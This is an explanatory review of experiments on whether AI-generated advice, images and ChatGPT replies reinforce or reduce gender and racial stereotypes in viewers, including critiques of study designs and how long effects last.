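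In all four experiments, participants accepted challenging advice about women as often as reinforcing advice, but they accepted challenging advice about men less often. The starting point doesn't obviously explain this difference. Allan and colleagues suggest that it arises because equality campaigns have challenged stereotypes of women for decades, but not those of men. If the pattern extends from traits to jobs, a picture of a male nurse may meet more resistance than one of a female engineer.

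### What neutral advice did

In the third experiment, the neutral descriptions reduced participants' bias to a level indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth, a significant bias remained, and participants chose the neutral traits less often than in the third.

The experiments differed mainly in their instructions to GPT-3.5. In the third, the model had to use the three supplied traits word for word, and its neutral descriptions contained 2.32 of them on average, compared with 1.71 without that rule. Participants had to choose from a list that included those words, so descriptions that paraphrased the traits helped them less.

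But that can't be the whole explanation. Descriptions built from male-typical traits lost even more of their words, falling from 2.43 to 1.04, and both reinforcing and challenging advice still worked about as well as before. Neutral text may be easier to disregard because a paraphrase of a neutral trait suggests neither gender. Chance could also play a part, since each neutral group had fewer than 70 people and Allan and colleagues report no direct test of whether the remaining bias differed between the two experiments.

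Challenging advice was too strong to produce unbiased first impressions, and neutral advice was sometimes too weak. A developer who aims for neutrality should check that users take the neutral output into account, because it has no effect if they ignore it.

These experiments show how people choose while the advice is on the screen, which is relevant to a recruiter reading an AI summary of a candidate. They don't show that anyone's stereotypes changed, because participants never judged another set of faces afterwards without the advice. All the faces were of young White adults, and GPT-3.5 is now an old model.

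### Pictures with different mixes of people

Pictures don't recommend anything, so any effect on viewers has to come from what they take the pictures to show. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* tested this in four studies. Participants saw six generated pictures, answered questions about each person's appearance, and then estimated a percentage:

| Percentage to estimate | Uncorrected set | Corrected set |
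|---|---|---|
| White people among US chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups |
| Men among US accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men and three women |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Men with varied facial hair |
| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with covered heads | Three with and three without |

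The corrected sets lowered all four estimates compared with those of people who saw no pictures. The uncorrected sets raised every estimate except the one about White people. The last two rows are about how a group is portrayed, so changing how it looks can shift beliefs even when the number of people from that group stays the same.

The researchers count a lower estimate as less bias, although it would be less accurate for a viewer who was right to begin with. Someone who has just noted the gender of six accountants may also use those six as a hint when the next question asks about accountants. None of the sets reversed the usual gender majority, so the study supports equal shares over an exaggerated stereotype but doesn't test a counter-stereotypical target.

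*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured a choice instead of an estimate. Participants saw six real faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers in groups of three for 1.5 seconds. Of these pictures, 85% showed White men. Afterwards, participants repeated the first task without the generated pictures on the screen.

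The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. This is better evidence of a change in judgment than choices made while advice is visible, and it shows that very brief viewing is enough to cause such a change. But no group saw balanced pictures, so the experiment shows the harm of an uncorrected model, while the benefit of correcting it can only be inferred.

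In another of their experiments, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, and on each trial saw a program's answer after giving their own. With an accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With a program that overstated the figure, their answers drifted upward. The two programs had equally large effects, yet participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

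If generated pictures affect people in the same way, pictures that match the makeup of the workforce should make beliefs about it more accurate, which is a reason to use real-world shares. However, every dot display had a correct answer, and participants knew the program was estimating it. A viewer who takes a picture of a firefighter as an illustration has no reason to learn a percentage from it.

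Labelling pictures as AI-generated may not protect viewers. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* found no significant difference in the pictures' effect whether participants thought an AI or an artist had made them. In a task about facial expressions, Glickman and Sharot found that people adopted more of an AI's bias when they knew it came from an AI than when they thought it came from another person.

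Pictures may also influence people more than text does. In the 2024 study of online images by Guilbeault and colleagues, people who looked up occupations through images reported stronger gender associations than people who used text, and the text group did not differ from a control group. The average difference was small, at 0.06 on a scale from −1 (entirely female) to 1, but it was much larger for some occupations. The rating for "model" was −0.32 after text and −0.62 after images.

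Correcting outputs can change what people do without changing what they believe. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments in which 2,994 US adults chose among AI-made pictures. They made fewer biased choices when the selection contained less stereotypical content, but awareness of the problem did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. Part of the drop in biased choices is probably mechanical, because people can't choose a picture they aren't offered. That drop may still be what matters for the illustrations that end up on websites.

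To compare the neutral and counter-stereotypical aims directly, researchers would need to show people images with several gender ratios, including one past an equal split. They could extend the design of *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, in which 130 Americans saw image search results with either 90% or 50% men for occupations that few of them knew, such as "peruker" (a wigmaker). Unfamiliar occupations reduce the influence of earlier beliefs. Researchers could add a set with 30% men, then repeat the test with familiar occupations to see whether the tilt toward women corrects an exaggerated belief or creates a new error.

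### Counter-stereotypical pictures and the problem of exceptions

One older experiment did use pictures that all contradicted a stereotype, though they came from the web and a picture database. In *Counter-stereotypical pictures as a strategy for overcoming spontaneous gender stereotypes* (Finnegan, Oakhill and Garnham, 2015), 30 students saw pairs of words such as "nurse" and "father" and judged whether both could describe one person. The correct answer for such pairs is yes, but someone answering quickly may say no.

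Between two rounds of this task, the students looked at 24 pictures of people such as a female bricklayer and a male make-up artist, and answered questions about each person's pay, hobbies, job satisfaction and private life. Accuracy on pairs that contradicted a stereotype rose from 74.9% to about 84.7%, still below the accuracy on other pairs. In a second experiment, 34 students saw stereotypical pictures instead, and their accuracy barely changed.

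The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the second group began at 83.2%. Both groups finished at nearly the same level, and the first may have improved more simply because it had more room to. Finnegan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise caution. They also describe three ways in which people can respond to examples that contradict a stereotype:

- **Bookkeeping:** each example changes the stereotype a little, so change is slow and needs many examples.
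- **Conversion:** a few striking examples change it quickly.
- **Subtyping:** people put the examples in a category of their own, such as "female bricklayers", and keep their old belief about bricklayers.

They think the rapid improvement fits conversion best and doubt that students could explain away so many exceptions. But the word task can't distinguish conversion from subtyping, because a student who regards female bricklayers as rare exceptions would still agree that a bricklayer can be somebody's mother.

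The students' answers about the pictures contain a hint of subtyping. On a scale from 1 (traditional) to 3 (non-traditional), they rated the private lives of people in counter-stereotypical jobs 1.72 on average, compared with 1.59 for people in stereotypical jobs. The difference is slight, but it suggests that they imagined the exceptions as somewhat different from other people in more than their jobs.

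Subtyping gives developers a reason to check how a model describes people as well as how often each group appears. If a model makes half of its engineers women but describes them as young and "empowered", as Mickel and colleagues found for GPT-4o mini, readers can more easily treat those women as a special kind of engineer. Ordinary and varied examples should be harder to set apart. This is a prediction from psychology, and it applies whether a model shows groups equally or deliberately over-represents the counter-stereotypical one.

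### Replies written by ChatGPT

A model can also argue against a stereotype in words. Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues tested such replies on 1,247 US participants in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*. Each participant read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. A control group read only about neutral topics such as travel. For the other three groups, half of the exchanges began with a stereotype about women, such as the claim that they are bad at science. One of these groups saw noncommittal replies, another saw ChatGPT replies that offered contrary facts, and the third saw ChatGPT replies that pointed out that anyone can have the trait.

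Participants then took an *Implicit Association Test*, which measures how quickly people sort words. They used one key for women's names and family words and another for men's names and career words, and then the family and career words swapped keys. Someone who associates women with family and men with careers will be slower after the swap. Researchers call this association *implicit bias*, as opposed to the *explicit bias* people report when asked.

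Neither kind of reply significantly changed implicit or explicit bias across all participants. Yet participants rated the replies' effectiveness at 63 and 64 out of 100, so a developer can't substitute such ratings for measuring their effect on bias.

Among people over 35, those who read contrary facts showed less implicit bias than the control group, but among younger people, especially women, those who read them showed more. These differences are suggestive at best, because Kiritchenko and colleagues compared many subgroups and counted results as significant up to a p-value of 0.09 rather than the usual 0.05.

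The trial provides limited evidence about counter-stereotypical outputs in general. Each reply followed a blunt statement of the stereotype, whereas a picture of a female engineer can be shown without stating one. Participants saw only five replies, which dealt with topics such as driving and emotional stability, while the test measured an association with family and careers. The researchers also didn't check whether ChatGPT's "facts" were true, which anyone using such replies in public would need to do.

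### How long the effects last

All the measurements so far took place during the session or immediately afterwards. Psychologists have longer-term evidence, mainly about implicit racial bias. In 2014, Calvin Lai and co-authors compared 17 short interventions. Eight reduced implicit preference for White over Black people, according to *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction*, but none consistently changed people's openly stated preferences. Finnegan and colleagues report that exposure to counter-stereotypical examples was the most effective category, with an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations.

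In a 2016 follow-up, Lai and co-authors tested nine interventions, all of which worked at first (*Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*). None still had an effect after a delay of several hours to several days (*Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes*). A 2019 systematic review, *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes*, found no method reliable enough for practical use.

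The main exception is a training programme with 91 students, described in *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*. The students' implicit bias fell and was still lower eight weeks later. The programme taught five techniques, including imagining counter-stereotypical people, that Raj and colleagues later adapted for language models. Two larger trials confirmed that the training made people more aware of bias and more concerned about it. But *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* notes that other researchers had not reproduced the lasting fall in implicit bias. The students had also enrolled in a course and practised deliberate habits, which is very different from scrolling past a picture.

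People may also see generated content every day, rather than in a single session, so an effect that fades within days could persist if new pictures keep renewing it. In the facial expression task, a biased AI's influence did grow with repetition. Participants gave the answer the AI favoured 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last. But this increase occurred within one experiment, and Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the bias lasts.

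This uncertainty applies to the harm of uncorrected pictures as much as to the benefit of corrected ones. A developer can't reasonably cite a five-minute experiment as proof that biased pictures entrench stereotypes and then dismiss an equally short one about balanced pictures. To show that either kind of picture has a lasting effect, researchers would have to give people different generators for months and test their stereotypes again after they stopped using them.

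### Ambitions and beliefs about discrimination

Some advocates care less about viewers' estimates than about whether more young people consider an occupation. One result on actual behaviour comes from a study by Palffy and co-authors, cited by Kiritchenko and colleagues. Counter-stereotypical messages and role models increased young women's applications for technical and scientific jobs, but did not increase young men's applications for healthcare jobs. This resembles the resistance to advice that challenged stereotypes about men, although applying for a job is very different from choosing a trait for a stranger.

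Role models can also discourage people. In a study by Rudman and Phelan that Kiritchenko and colleagues describe, women who read biographies of people in non-traditional roles, such as a female surgeon, came to see themselves less as leaders and lost interest in traditionally male occupations, possibly because they compared themselves unfavorably with very successful people. A generator that produces flawless, award-winning women for the prompt "a successful engineer" could have the same effect, though no experiment described here tested that.

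The effect of a picture also depends on what the viewer looks for. In *Counter-Stereotypes and Feminism Promote Leadership Aspirations in Highly Identified Women*, Leicht, Gocłowska and colleagues (2017) showed 208 women one of two fairly neutral pictures. One showed a woman with a laptop, a phone and a baby. Half the participants described what was stereotypical about the woman in their picture, and half described what was not. Both groups saw the same pictures, but those who described what was not stereotypical rated the woman's competence at 6.35 out of 7, compared with 5.96 in the other group.

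The task also affected how participants' identities related to their ambitions. Among women who looked for what was not stereotypical, those who identified more strongly with other women were more willing to lead in an imagined work situation. Among those who looked for stereotypes, this link held only for committed feminists. Participants answered right after the task, and answers about an imagined situation are weak evidence about careers.

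Counter-stereotypical examples may have a downside even when they change beliefs as intended. Clayton Critcher and Jane Risen found in 2014 that seeing people who had succeeded against a stereotype of their group made others discount the barriers that group faces. The experiments used real people as examples and did not involve AI, but the finding gives some support to the worry that outputs showing groups in equal or counter-stereotypical shares can hide discrimination.

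Pictures that match the workforce should carry less of this risk, but they show few examples that might encourage people. The picture experiments above covered percentages, likely jobs and appearance, but not discrimination, so a correction could score well in all of them and still make people less willing to believe that barriers exist.
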